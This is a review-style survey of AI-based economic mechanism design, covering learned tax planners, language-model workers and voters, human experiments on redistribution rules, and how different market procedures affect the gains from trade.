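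where C is the number of coins it holds and L is all its labour so far. The constant η, here 0.23, determines how quickly additional coins lose their value. An agent's first 100 coins add 45 to its utility, and the next 100 add only 32.

The formula shows how a tax can stop an agent from working. Suppose one of four agents already holds 1,000 coins and could build a house worth 16 more. This income would add about 3.3 to its utility. Building would subtract 2.1 and gathering the materials at least another 0.42, so the house is worth the effort. Now suppose the agent pays a 50 per cent tax on the income and the four agents share the revenue equally. The agent ends up with 10 of the 16 coins, which add only about 2.0 to its utility, so it does better to stop working.

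A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The brackets follow the US federal tax code of 2018, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars, so the top bracket begins at about 510 coins. The rates are marginal, meaning that each applies only to the part of an agent's income within its bracket. The planner can set each rate to any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of the year, the program taxes the coins each agent has gained and divides the revenue equally among all agents.

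The planner sees incomes, holdings and market prices. Its reward is the change in social welfare, measured either as equality times productivity or as a sum of utilities that gives poorer agents more weight. Zheng and colleagues call the second measure utilitarian welfare.

### Gatherers and builders

Even without taxes, the agents learned to divide the work. In a typical game that Zheng and colleagues describe in the first version of the study, from 2020, the four agents could earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The two least skilled agents never built. One gathered wood and the other stone, and both sold what they found. The most skilled agent did almost nothing but build, while the second most skilled built several houses early, then switched to gathering and selling.

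Incentives help explain these roles, which nobody programmed. If wood and stone each sell for 6 coins, the least skilled agent gets 12 coins for a pair, more than the 11.3 it would earn from a house, and it avoids the labour of building. The most skilled agent can buy the same pair for 12 coins and build a house that earns 22.2. The agents' starting positions on the map also affect which roles they take.

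Specialisation is a standard feature of real economies, so its appearance here gives some reason to trust the simulation. It also makes the agents dependent on one another, which matters for taxes.

### Training workers and planner together

Zheng and colleagues call their method two-level reinforcement learning because the workers learn to respond to taxes while the planner learns to set them. Each side disturbs the other's learning. A new tax rate may make a way of working less profitable, and a change in the workers' behaviour may reduce the welfare that a schedule produces. The planner can also misjudge a good schedule if the workers haven't yet learned how to respond to it.

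Training is most fragile at the start. An untrained agent moves at random, which uses labour but seldom produces a house. It can easily learn that doing nothing is best, especially if the planner tries very high taxes. Once all the agents stop working, the planner has no income to tax, so it has nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

1. The agents first train without taxes. Labour costs almost nothing at the beginning and rises to its full level, so the agents discover how to earn before effort becomes expensive.
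2. Taxes then begin, with a ceiling of 10 per cent on every rate. The ceiling rises to 100 per cent over 27 million steps.
3. Early in this phase, the planner receives a bonus for being unpredictable, which makes its tax rates close to random. Because the agents can see the current rates, they learn how to respond to many different schedules.
4. The bonus then shrinks, and the planner increasingly chooses the schedules that raise welfare. Both sides continue to learn until the tax phase has lasted a billion steps.

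In each round of training, the planner's network also gets only 4 updates for every 40 to the agents' network. By the time the planner starts choosing taxes in earnest, the workers already respond sensibly to most of them. This makes it less likely that a tax schedule succeeds only because the workers haven't yet learned how to respond to it.

### The Saez formula as a benchmark

A good score means little without something to compare it with. The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Raising the marginal rate at a certain income brings in more money from everybody who earns above that level, but it discourages people who earn about that much. The formula balances these effects:

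best rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to a coin held by people above that income, compared with one held by the average person. The number a rises with the amount of income at that level and falls with the number of people above it. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If G is 0.25, a is 2 and the elasticity is 0.87, the best rate is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.74), or about 30 per cent. Raising the elasticity to 3 lowers the best rate to 11 per cent.

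Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy simple enough for the formula to be exactly right. It had 100 agents with different hourly wages, who decided once how long to work, and nobody's choice affected anybody else's earnings. The trained planner produced nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, and the small difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Both schedules did much better than a version of the US schedule and better than no taxes. The planner was given no economic theory, so this is good evidence that the training method can find the right answer where one exists.

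No exact answer exists for Gather-Trade-Build. There the researchers tuned the Saez formula by trying many elasticities and keeping the one that produced the most welfare. In an open map with four agents, the learned taxes beat the tuned formula by more than 8 per cent on utilitarian welfare and more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The 2020 version reported a gain of 16 per cent on equality times productivity, but against a Saez tax with an estimated elasticity instead of a tuned one. The later comparison is therefore fairer, although other settings also changed between the versions.

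The planner also produced the highest welfare in four other scenarios, where water divided the map and only some agents could reach both materials. In one of them, its lead over the US tax schedule on equality times productivity was small enough to be due to chance.

The learned taxes differed from all the alternatives. In the four-agent world, marginal rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under the learned taxes, the most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the other tax systems, and the less skilled agents earned 9 per cent more from trading.

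### A tax on one agent that others pay

The gain from trading points to a weakness in the Saez formula. In the four-agent world, only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. When the tax rate in that bracket rises, this agent buys less wood and stone, and the prices of both fall. The two least skilled agents then earn less, even though the higher rate does not apply to any of their income. The formula leaves out this loss because it accounts only for how people respond to their own tax rates.

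The problem also shows up in the elasticity. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at 0.87 using a common method in economics, exposing the agents to different flat taxes and measuring how much total income changed. But the Saez tax produced the most welfare with an elasticity of about 3, which leads to much lower rates. They attribute a significant part of the gap to interaction between agents. Because every agent faced the same flat tax, the estimate did not measure how a tax on high incomes alone affects agents with low incomes.

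The figure of 3 is the value that makes a one-period formula work best in a ten-year economy, not a measurement of how strongly the agents respond to taxes. It may therefore also compensate for differences between the formula and the economy, such as the agents' freedom to choose the year in which they earn their income.

### Saving tax by earning unevenly

High-earning agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, and they paid less tax than if they had spread the same total evenly across years. The rules make this easy because they count only coins as income, so an agent can stockpile wood and stone one year and use them to build houses the next.

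A made-up tax schedule shows why this works. Suppose the marginal rate is 10 per cent on income up to 40 coins, 50 per cent from 40 to 100, and 10 per cent above 100. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 4 + 30 = 34 a year, or 68 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays 4 + 30 + 10 = 44. It saves 24 coins on the same total income because it passes through the middle bracket only once. In a group of four that shares tax revenue equally, it would also lose its quarter share of those 24 coins, for a net gain of 18.

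Suppose instead that the rates rise with income, from 10 per cent up to 40 coins to 30 per cent between 40 and 100 and 50 per cent above 100. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 22 a year, or 44 in total. A worker who earns all 200 coins in the second year pays 4 + 18 + 50 = 72. If the rates rise with income and stay the same from year to year, shifting a coin from a poor year to a rich one puts it in the same bracket or a more heavily taxed one, so uneven earning can never reduce the total tax. Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming under the US schedule, in which the rates rise from 10 to 37 per cent.

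The planner's own tax schedule encourages gaming because its rates fall above 160 coins. It still produced higher welfare than the other schedules, and the reported gains already account for the lost revenue because the agents were gaming the schedule throughout training. Forbidding falling rates would prevent this kind of avoidance, but it would also remove any welfare gains from those rates.

### A test with people

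In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game under four tax systems, in random order. Players' pay depended on the utility they achieved and averaged $11.26 for about half an hour.

The schedule was one of the fixed schedules that had done well with AI agents, and it had high rates between 39 and 160 coins. The researchers did not retrain it, but they divided all the bracket limits by three because people earned far less than the trained agents. It did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards poorer players.

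The result is encouraging, but it leaves the central claim untested. The researchers removed trade from the game because they could not find a trading screen that people could use well enough. Without trade, a tax on the best builder cannot lower the price of somebody else's wood, the effect that the Saez formula had missed. The human players also behaved differently from the agents, and some used houses to block others from the materials.

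The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had earned fewer than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or idle players. But total earnings are part of the score, so this filter would also remove the worst results of a tax that discouraged work.

### Objections to the method

All the workers run on the same neural network. Each has its own memory and sees its own skill and surroundings, which is enough for some to become gatherers and others builders. Sharing the network makes training more efficient, because whatever one worker learns is available to the rest. But unlike real taxpayers, the workers cannot differ in how they learn or in what they have worked out, so a trick for saving tax is available either to all of them or to none.

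The agents can also respond to taxes only in ways that the program allows. They choose among 50 actions, 44 of which are offers to trade, and they cannot hide income, move abroad or campaign for a lower rate. The evidence that the learned taxes withstand strategic behaviour therefore covers only changes in the amount, type and timing of work. Rawat gives this limitation as one of two reasons for calling the result "suggestive rather than decisive".

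Rawat's other reason is that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare formula. In the simulations, the Saez tax always beat the US schedule on utilitarian welfare, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. Zheng and colleagues regard the free choice of formula as an advantage, since the planner can pursue any goal that a designer can calculate. That is true, but it means the planner can help people who disagree about the goal only by showing them what each goal would lead to.

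It is also unclear what kind of solution the training finds. Rawat points out that Zheng and colleagues do not name the equilibrium that planner and workers should reach, or test whether a different starting procedure would lead to another one. They repeated each experiment five or ten times, which guards against a lucky run, but every run introduced labour costs and taxes in the same order. This matters in practice because a related simulation that Rawat reviews, with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, could settle into several quite different outcomes.

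A government would find it hardest to accept that nobody can explain the taxes. Zheng and colleagues write that "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules. In the divided maps, for example, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins more lightly than low incomes when the two most skilled agents lived in the half with more resources, and more heavily when they did not. The researchers see this as a sign that the method adapts to circumstances. It may be, but a government would have to know which of these cases its economy resembled before using either schedule. The researchers say their results are not ready for real policy, and they call for taxes that people can understand and simulations calibrated to real data.

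### Cheaper planners and larger economies

Training also takes a lot of computation. A billion steps produce a planner for one map and one welfare formula, and changing either requires another run. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether so much training is necessary by replacing everything the planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with a row of ones, removing all information about incomes, holdings and prices. Its performance did not change. They ran this test only three times, but it suggests that the best taxes in this world are seven rates that do not need to respond to events. The gains over the Saez tax could still be real, but a much simpler search might have found them.

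Their own planner is a language model. It takes as input a description of the economy and a list of the rules it has already tried, with the welfare each produced, and generates new rules. The workers, which are still reinforcement learning agents, adapt to the new rules, and the program adds those rules and the resulting welfare to the list. The language model's parameters never change.

Gasztowtt and colleagues tested this planner in versions of Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents, and in a small game in which some players must give up points to open a door for the others. In Harvest, the planner taxed agents according to how many apples they had recently picked. In the other games, it set rewards for particular actions. The table compares GPT-4o mini, one of the two small models they used, with the AI Economist.

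| Game | Steps until GPT-4o mini settled | Final welfare | Steps until the AI Economist settled | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 36,000 | 46.4 | 984,000 | 44.7 |
| Cleanup | 90,000 | 35.6 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 |
| Opening a door | 32 | 25.3 | 5,050 | 23.5 |

The language model needed far fewer trials, but in Cleanup it reached a worse result. The best policy there was to pay agents generously for cleaning, and the language models tended to avoid extreme values. They also did worse without the description of the game, so their speed comes partly from general knowledge that a planner starting from scratch lacks. The step counts leave out the time workers need to adapt to each new rule, although Gasztowtt and colleagues report the same overall trends when they include it. They did not test the language model in Gather-Trade-Build, so their study does not show whether it would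 match the learned taxes there.

*TaxAI* makes the economy larger and more realistic. It simulates up to 10,000 households that work, consume and save, together with a firm, a bank and a government that taxes income, wealth and consumption. The households' starting positions come from a 2022 survey of American family finances. With 100 households and social welfare as the goal, the best reinforcement learning method scored 3,722, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best solutions, scored 6.9. But with ten households and economic output as the goal, the genetic algorithm produced about five times as much as the best learning method. It gave no result for 1,000 households or more, where several learning methods still worked.

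Households in *TaxAI* also learned to pay less tax by working and consuming less. The study calls this tax evasion, but the program still collected everything they owed. As in Gather-Trade-Build, this is legal avoidance, so it provides no evidence about how many people would cheat.

A follow-up in the same simulated economy, which Rawat describes, treats the households as one large population that responds to the government's announced policy. Output per person under its planner was four times that under the Saez tax and nineteen times that under the 2022 US federal schedule. No change in income tax could plausibly multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so these gains suggest that the simulated economy reacts to taxes much more strongly than a real one would, even though its starting data are real.

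The results may also depend on the type of agent. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) built two similar worlds, one with the AI Economist's learning agents and one with language-model agents. Each world had six agents, which could build houses, trade them or sell building skill to one another. Dizaji ran the worlds under three governing systems, which differed in who decided how to invest the tax revenue: each agent for its own taxes, all agents by a vote, or the planner alone.

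The learning agents built the most houses relative to their trading when they voted. The language-model agents built the most under the planner's sole control if the planner's goal was equality, and under individual choice if its goal was productivity. Which system leads to the most building therefore seems to depend on the kind of agent, which is a reason to test a rule on more than one kind. But the evidence is too weak to prefer any of the three systems, because Dizaji averaged only two runs per system for the learning agents, measured building differently in the two worlds and describes the work as exploratory. The LLM Economist goes further by using language models for both the workers and the planner.

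By 2026, researchers were using learning planners for much more than income tax. Rawat's survey from March of that year covers simulated central banks and climate negotiations, including one simulation in which a club of regions that punished outsiders with tariffs sustained itself. The survey also shows that the method has little theoretical support. In nearly all the studies, convergence means that further training no longer changed the behaviour, and there is no proof that the result is an equilibrium. More elaborate learning algorithms do not always perform better. When one group compared nine algorithms for setting interest rates, a basic one that keeps its estimates in a table did best. Similarly, Gasztowtt and colleagues found that a simple trial-and-error search matched or beat the AI Economist in two of their three games.

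## Citizens who vote on the rules: the LLM Economist and related studies

The workers in the AI Economist had no say in their taxes. A planner set the rates to maximise a welfare formula that researchers chose, even though the ranking of tax systems depends on that formula. Voting would let citizens express their own preferences, so nobody would have to specify them in advance. But a selfish majority can also use its votes to take from everyone else. Several studies now let simulated citizens, and sometimes real people, choose between rules, and their results bear on both this benefit and this risk.

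### Workers and a planner that learn from their prompts

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tax problem with language models both setting the taxes and playing the workers. Their main experiments have 100 workers, all running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The program draws each worker's skill from a distribution that matches 2023 US census data. A worker's income is its skill multiplied by the hours it chooses to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Each worker also has a persona, such as a 32-year-old who runs a start-up and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, or a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more.

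Like the language-model planner that Gasztowtt and colleagues built, the workers and the planner here learn from past results in their prompts. The program even supplies some conclusions for the workers, such as that a worker whose utility fell when it worked less should now work more. The planner sees summaries of incomes and utilities, the best tax schedule so far, and the welfare that schedule produced. It can then change the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. All revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

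As in the AI Economist, the workers need time to adapt before the planner changes the tax schedule again. Welfare reached 62 per cent of the best known level with tax years of 8 steps and 90 per cent with tax years of 128 steps. Longer years brought no further gain. The planner's success also depends partly on a search procedure that the researchers wrote into its prompt. In one test, removing the instruction to settle on the best schedule found so far cut the result from 85 to 63 per cent.

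### More welfare than US taxes, less than Saez

Karten and colleagues measure social welfare by dividing each worker's utility by its pre-tax income and adding up the results. If two workers have the same utility, one who earns 50,000 dollars counts four times as much as one who earns 200,000. This favours the poor, but it also means the score can rise when people earn less, because a worker whose income halves counts twice as much. The distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable in the reported runs, which suggests that the planner did not exploit this.

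In one version of the economy, a worker's utility depends only on after-tax income and hours worked. In the other, utility also falls if the language model, responding as the worker's persona, gives a response expressing dissatisfaction with the worker's taxes. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility.

The main results come from the version with the penalty. The planner's schedule produced 93 per cent more welfare than the 2024 US federal rates, and a Saez schedule produced 114 per cent more. The Saez schedule also did better than the planner's in the simpler, three-bracket version. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improves on Saez.

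However, the comparison is not a clean test of the Saez formula. In the seven-bracket economy, the researchers could not estimate the elasticity that the formula needs, so they started from the planner's tax schedule, tried small changes, and kept the best result. The "Saez" result therefore mainly shows that a better schedule existed close to the planner's.

The gain over US rates is also hard to interpret. If the penalty has halved a worker's utility, satisfying that worker raises utility by 100 per cent without any extra income. For one worker that Karten and colleagues followed, the penalty lowered utility by about 30,000 units at first and by almost nothing in the last tax year. Much of the 93 per cent could therefore come from matching taxes to opinions that a language model wrote into the personas.

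Karten and colleagues also assume that skills never change, so a tax cannot discourage anybody from learning new ones. They assume that workers adjust their hours immediately. Workers also cannot trade with one another, which rules out the price effects that the Saez formula missed in Gather-Trade-Build.

This planner at least pursues a formula that gives weight to the poor. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to hand out jobs to 12 smaller models and told them after each round how efficient and how equal the results were. Most favoured efficiency and accepted severe inequality. Every model scored lower on the product of the two measures than a simple program that gave each job to whoever had received the fewest. Citizens under such a planner would have reason to want a way to replace it.

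### Two voters against one, and a hundred voters

In the democratic version of the LLM Economist, workers vote at the end of each tax year for the next planner, who sets the taxes. Each candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax schedule. One candidate reasoned that founders would support lower rates in the middle brackets and that teachers would accept a modest increase at the top. It also promised a larger rebate for research, although the planner can change only the tax rates.

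Karten and colleagues report one run with three workers, in which two kept electing each other as planner. Those two workers' utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. They call this a "tyranny of the masses" and point out that nobody had programmed it.

Two workers clearly held on to power, but it is less clear that they took anything from the third. Because everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, the lowest earner cannot lose money unless some tax rates are negative. A higher earner can lose money, but with rates below 100 per cent it still ends up with at least as much as anyone who earned less before tax. The gap in utility may therefore reflect differences in skill or effort, or the penalty for a persona whose views on tax never prevailed. Comparing the third worker's utility with its utility under an unelected planner would help to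 separate these explanations.

The second run had 100 workers and three tax brackets, and the leader changed almost every year. Each new leader reset the taxes. Welfare rose sharply when a leader found an unusually good tax schedule and drifted when a poor one was in force. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when citizens want different things, because each new leader tries something new.

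If so, the benefit may come from trying many schedules rather than from the voters' judgement. Replacing the planner at random each year would test this. Two runs with different numbers of workers also cannot show whether larger electorates exploit minorities less.

There is better evidence that language-model voters can choose well when their interests coincide. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied groups, mostly of eight agents, that harvest a shared resource. Four of the eight were candidates, with characters ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the other four voted on their plans. In groups with one candidate of each type, group-minded candidates won most of the votes and competitive ones often got none. Across all the experiments, welfare was 55 per cent higher in groups with elections than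 in groups without leaders, and 17 per cent higher than in groups with a permanent leader.

The average for permanent leaders includes some very bad leaders. In the runs where GPT-4o agents were told to be truthful, groups with elections harvested 179 units on average. Groups with a permanent leader harvested 221 if the leader cared about the group as well as itself, but only 101 if it was competitive. Elections therefore protected groups from the worst leaders, but groups did better still under the best permanent leader. The advantage over leaderless groups may also come partly from the candidates, since the altruistic ones took very little and the leaderless groups had no such members. Because everybody loses when a shared resource collapses, these elections hardly tested whether a majority would exploit a minority.

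### A rule that had to win real votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, gave real people a vote in a game where one player was often richer than the other three. The game is the coin game described earlier, again with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, played for ten rounds. One player receives 10 coins a round. The other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where they also receive 10. A redistribution rule determines how the pot is divided.

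The researchers began with three rules that political philosophers have defended. The strict egalitarian rule divides the pot equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins to each player for every coin they contributed. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 2 out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. The table shows what players would end a round with if the poorer ones had 2 coins each and contributed both.

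| Rule | Rich player contributes 10: rich / each poor | Rich player keeps 10: rich / each poor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10 / 3.2 |

The poor players want the rich player to contribute under a rule that shares the proceeds, but only the libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile for the rich player. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not.

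To find a more popular rule, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues first trained neural networks on about 4,000 earlier records to imitate how people had played. These virtual players were more likely to vote for a rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with, because people's votes in trials had depended most on this ratio. A reinforcement learning agent then searched for the redistribution rule that would win the most virtual votes.

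New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. Each rule's chance of governing the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. With two options, this method gave players no reason to vote against their real preference.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
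| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule won most narrowly against the liberal egalitarian rule, which it resembles. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes when paired with the liberal egalitarian rule, but the difference between the two rules was not reliable. The AI's main change was a sanction that returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

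The rule trained on "rational" players comes closest to a test of majority exploitation. These virtual players learned to maximise their own returns instead of imitating people. When wealth was unequal, the rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players and gave little to the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players were worse off as well. The rule lost the vote even in the most unequal groups, although a purely selfish majority might be expected to like its payouts.

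So selfish voters could reject a rule that exploited the rich player without caring about that player. They had experienced ten rounds of the consequences, and the rich player could protect itself by keeping its coins. A minority whose wealth the majority can seize would not have this protection. The AI's rule also redistributed from the rich player to the poorer ones, though more mildly, and won against the libertarian rule at every level of inequality. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's goal.

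### From votes to a pool that can run dry

Every round of the voting experiments started with fresh coins, but in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied a common pool that players could exhaust. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a planner allocates units to four players, who decide how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grow by 40 per cent before they go back into the pool. The AI planner maximised the total that players took home, rather than votes as in the earlier experiments.

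With real players, equal allocations usually led to collapse, and only 5 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds. Proportional allocation, based on each player's last return, sustained 60 per cent of games, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The AI planner excluded such players for only about one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It sustained 65 per cent of games, about half of those with all four players, and total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional allocation.

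The researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates this planner. It mixes equal and proportional allocation, and the weight on equal shares is the fraction of the pool that remains, raised to the power of 22. With 180 units left, the weight is 0.9²², or about 10 per cent, and it reaches 100 per cent only when the pool is full. A retrained AI planner produced higher total earnings than this rule, but earnings were more equal under the rule. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

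This supports the first half of the argument, because asking people revealed something the planner's goal had left out. It also counts against the idea that people judge rules only by how much they earn. But the preferences came from a questionnaire, which lacked the financial stakes of the earlier votes.

### Institutions that citizens can join

People can sometimes choose which institution to belong to, rather than having to live under whichever rule wins a vote. *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. Each of a society's 20 members receives tokens every round and can keep them, give them to others or use them to attack. Gifts make the recipient richer, attacks steal wealth, and both have more effect when a wealthy player makes them.

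Institutions are additional players that follow fixed scripts. They collect fees, punish attacks or unpaid fees, and redistribute what is left. They have no power until members pay them. The members use a simpler algorithm than a language model, with 100 different settings that together approximate how people play this game. Training favours the settings that make an agent richer, so agents choose institutions out of self-interest.

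Without any institution, societies that started out more unequal grew much less, because agents traded less and attacked more. Richards and colleagues do not treat this result as a prediction about real countries. Some economists expect inequality to rise during early growth as some people innovate before others, and the model cannot reproduce that pattern because trade is equally productive for every agent.

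The researchers also searched for the best government in each kind of society. When everybody started with equal wealth, the best governments for citizens held at most 3 per cent of society's wealth. When four of the 20 members were thieves who coordinated their attacks, the government needed at least 27 per cent. In a society as unequal as Great Britain in 2025, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, a government that gave equal weight to wealth and equality reduced the coefficient to about 0.20. Total wealth was 38 per cent higher than without a government, and the poorest gained most, but the initially rich ended up worse off.

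Richards and colleagues tested whether such a society would choose this kind of government. Members could join a similar institution that rewarded merit, join one that paid members back in proportion to their fees and so left inequality largely unchanged, or stay independent.

| Choice (rounded shares) | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that rewards merit | 70% | 2% | 2% | 39% |
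| Institution that repays in proportion to fees | 22% | 42% | 56% | 35% |
| Staying independent | 8% | 56% | 43% | 26% |

The merit institution had the most supporters but held only 3.8 per cent of society's wealth on average, against 13.9 per cent for its rival, whose members were richer. Support took the form of fees, so wealth counted for more than numbers, whereas the poor could have outvoted the rich in an election by head count. A rich minority getting its way was therefore a greater danger than a majority exploiting a minority.

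The poor still gained a lot from having institutions. Without them, lower-class agents struggled to find trading partners and left 35 per cent of their tokens unused. With two institutions to choose from, they left only 14 per cent unused, and the upper class attacked them less. Inequality still rose, but the Gini coefficient reached 0.64 after 80 rounds instead of 0.72.

In other pairings, agents preferred higher fees to lower ones by 59 per cent to 17, and a more vengeful institution to a milder one by 47 per cent to 18. The preferred institutions protected their members better. The most popular institution, with 87 per cent support, attacked anyone who did not belong to it. Once nearly everybody had joined, there were few people left for it to rob, and the society prospered. The institution thrived only if no other strong institution already existed to stop it.

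Such support is poor evidence of what the agents prefer, since they joined partly because staying outside was dangerous. A choice between institutions reveals a preference only if people can refuse without being punished, as the players in the Democratic AI experiments could.

### How far simulated voters stand in for people

The virtual players that imitate people have been the best at predicting how real people behave. In the common-pool experiments, they closely predicted how much real groups would earn, how equal the earnings would be, and how long the pool would last. They were accurate even under the simple allocation rule, although their training data included no games played under it. The "rational" players were a worse guide. The rule based on them was about as popular as the rule based on the imitative players when wealth was equal, but it failed when wealth was unequal.

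Good predictions in one short game do not guarantee good predictions elsewhere. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular problem in which researchers need a model of people to design a new rule, but need the rule to find out how people behave under it. Models that imitate people can also miss sudden changes in a whole group's behaviour. A method called HCMD-zero tries to avoid the circular problem by starting with a random rule, collecting people's votes, training a new rule on those votes and repeating the process. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

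Language-model voters have a weaker record. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections in seven countries, with voters whose prompts described their income, religion, district and usual party. Richer simulated voters leaned conservative, as they do in real data. But even the best of four models correctly predicted which party would win the most seats in only two countries, Germany and Japan, although the prompts included the previous election's vote shares. Its ranking of the parties was reasonably close to the real one in four countries.

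Onami and colleagues tested voters running on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Karten and colleagues used for their workers. They held a fictional election, told the voters the result and let them vote again. They measured how widely votes were spread by the effective number of candidates, which is 2 if two candidates share the vote equally. In single-seat districts, where voters have reason to abandon candidates who cannot win, theory predicts about 2, but the number fell from 4.61 to 1.48, roughly what an 80 to 20 split would give. The number also fell, by half, under proportional representation, where votes for smaller parties are much less likely to be wasted and the prompt did not name likely winners. Voters running on this model may simply follow the leader, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting the changes of government in the LLM Economist.

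Tacchetti and colleagues point out that participants who know their votes will train a future rule could vote to influence that rule instead of voting for what they prefer. The Democratic AI experiments avoided this problem only because players were choosing rules for a few more rounds of a game.

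## The same traders under five market rules

Voting on rules matters only if the rules change outcomes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured how much rules matter in a small market by changing the trading procedure while keeping the traders and their payoffs the same. The traders realised 89 per cent of the possible gains under the best procedure and 56 per cent under the worst.

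### Three trades worth 120

Four buyers and four sellers can each trade one unit per period. A buyer earns the value it places on the unit minus the price, a seller earns the price minus its cost, and anyone who does not trade earns nothing. The price only moves money from one trader to the other, so a trade adds the buyer's value minus the seller's cost to the group's total. Economists call this gain surplus. Pairing the highest value with the lowest cost, and so on down the list, gives the largest possible total:

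| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 50 | 85 | −35 |

The first three trades yield a surplus of 120, and the fourth would reduce it by 35. Any single price between 65 and 70 produces exactly these three trades. The third seller would refuse a lower price, and the third buyer would refuse a higher one. Economists call a price in this range competitive, because buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Buyers get between 42 and 54 per cent of the surplus at these prices.

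Chupilkin's agents ran on four models from 2025, and a single model played all eight traders in each market. Each agent was told its own value or cost and the history of earlier periods, but not the competitive price. Every combination of model and procedure ran for ten markets of five periods each.

### Five procedures and their losses

The procedures were all standard ones:

- **Call market.** Everyone submits one sealed bid or ask. The program matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, and stops when the bid falls below the ask. The price is the midpoint.
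- **Posted offers.** Each seller names a price. The buyers then choose at the same moment, and if several pick the same seller, only one gets the unit.
- **Posted bids.** Buyers name the prices, and sellers choose.
- **Continuous double auction.** Traders arrive one at a time in random order, once per period. Each can accept a standing offer, post a new one or pass.
- **Bilateral bargaining.** The program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each makes one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

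| Procedure | Surplus realised | Trades per period | Buyers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | Under half |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | Under half |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

Exaggeration does little harm in the call market because it usually changes only the price. If the buyer who values the good at 100 bids 80 and the seller whose cost is 30 asks 50, they still trade and still create a gain of 70. Only the third trade is easily lost, since its margin is 5, and losing it reduces the total gain by just 4 per cent.

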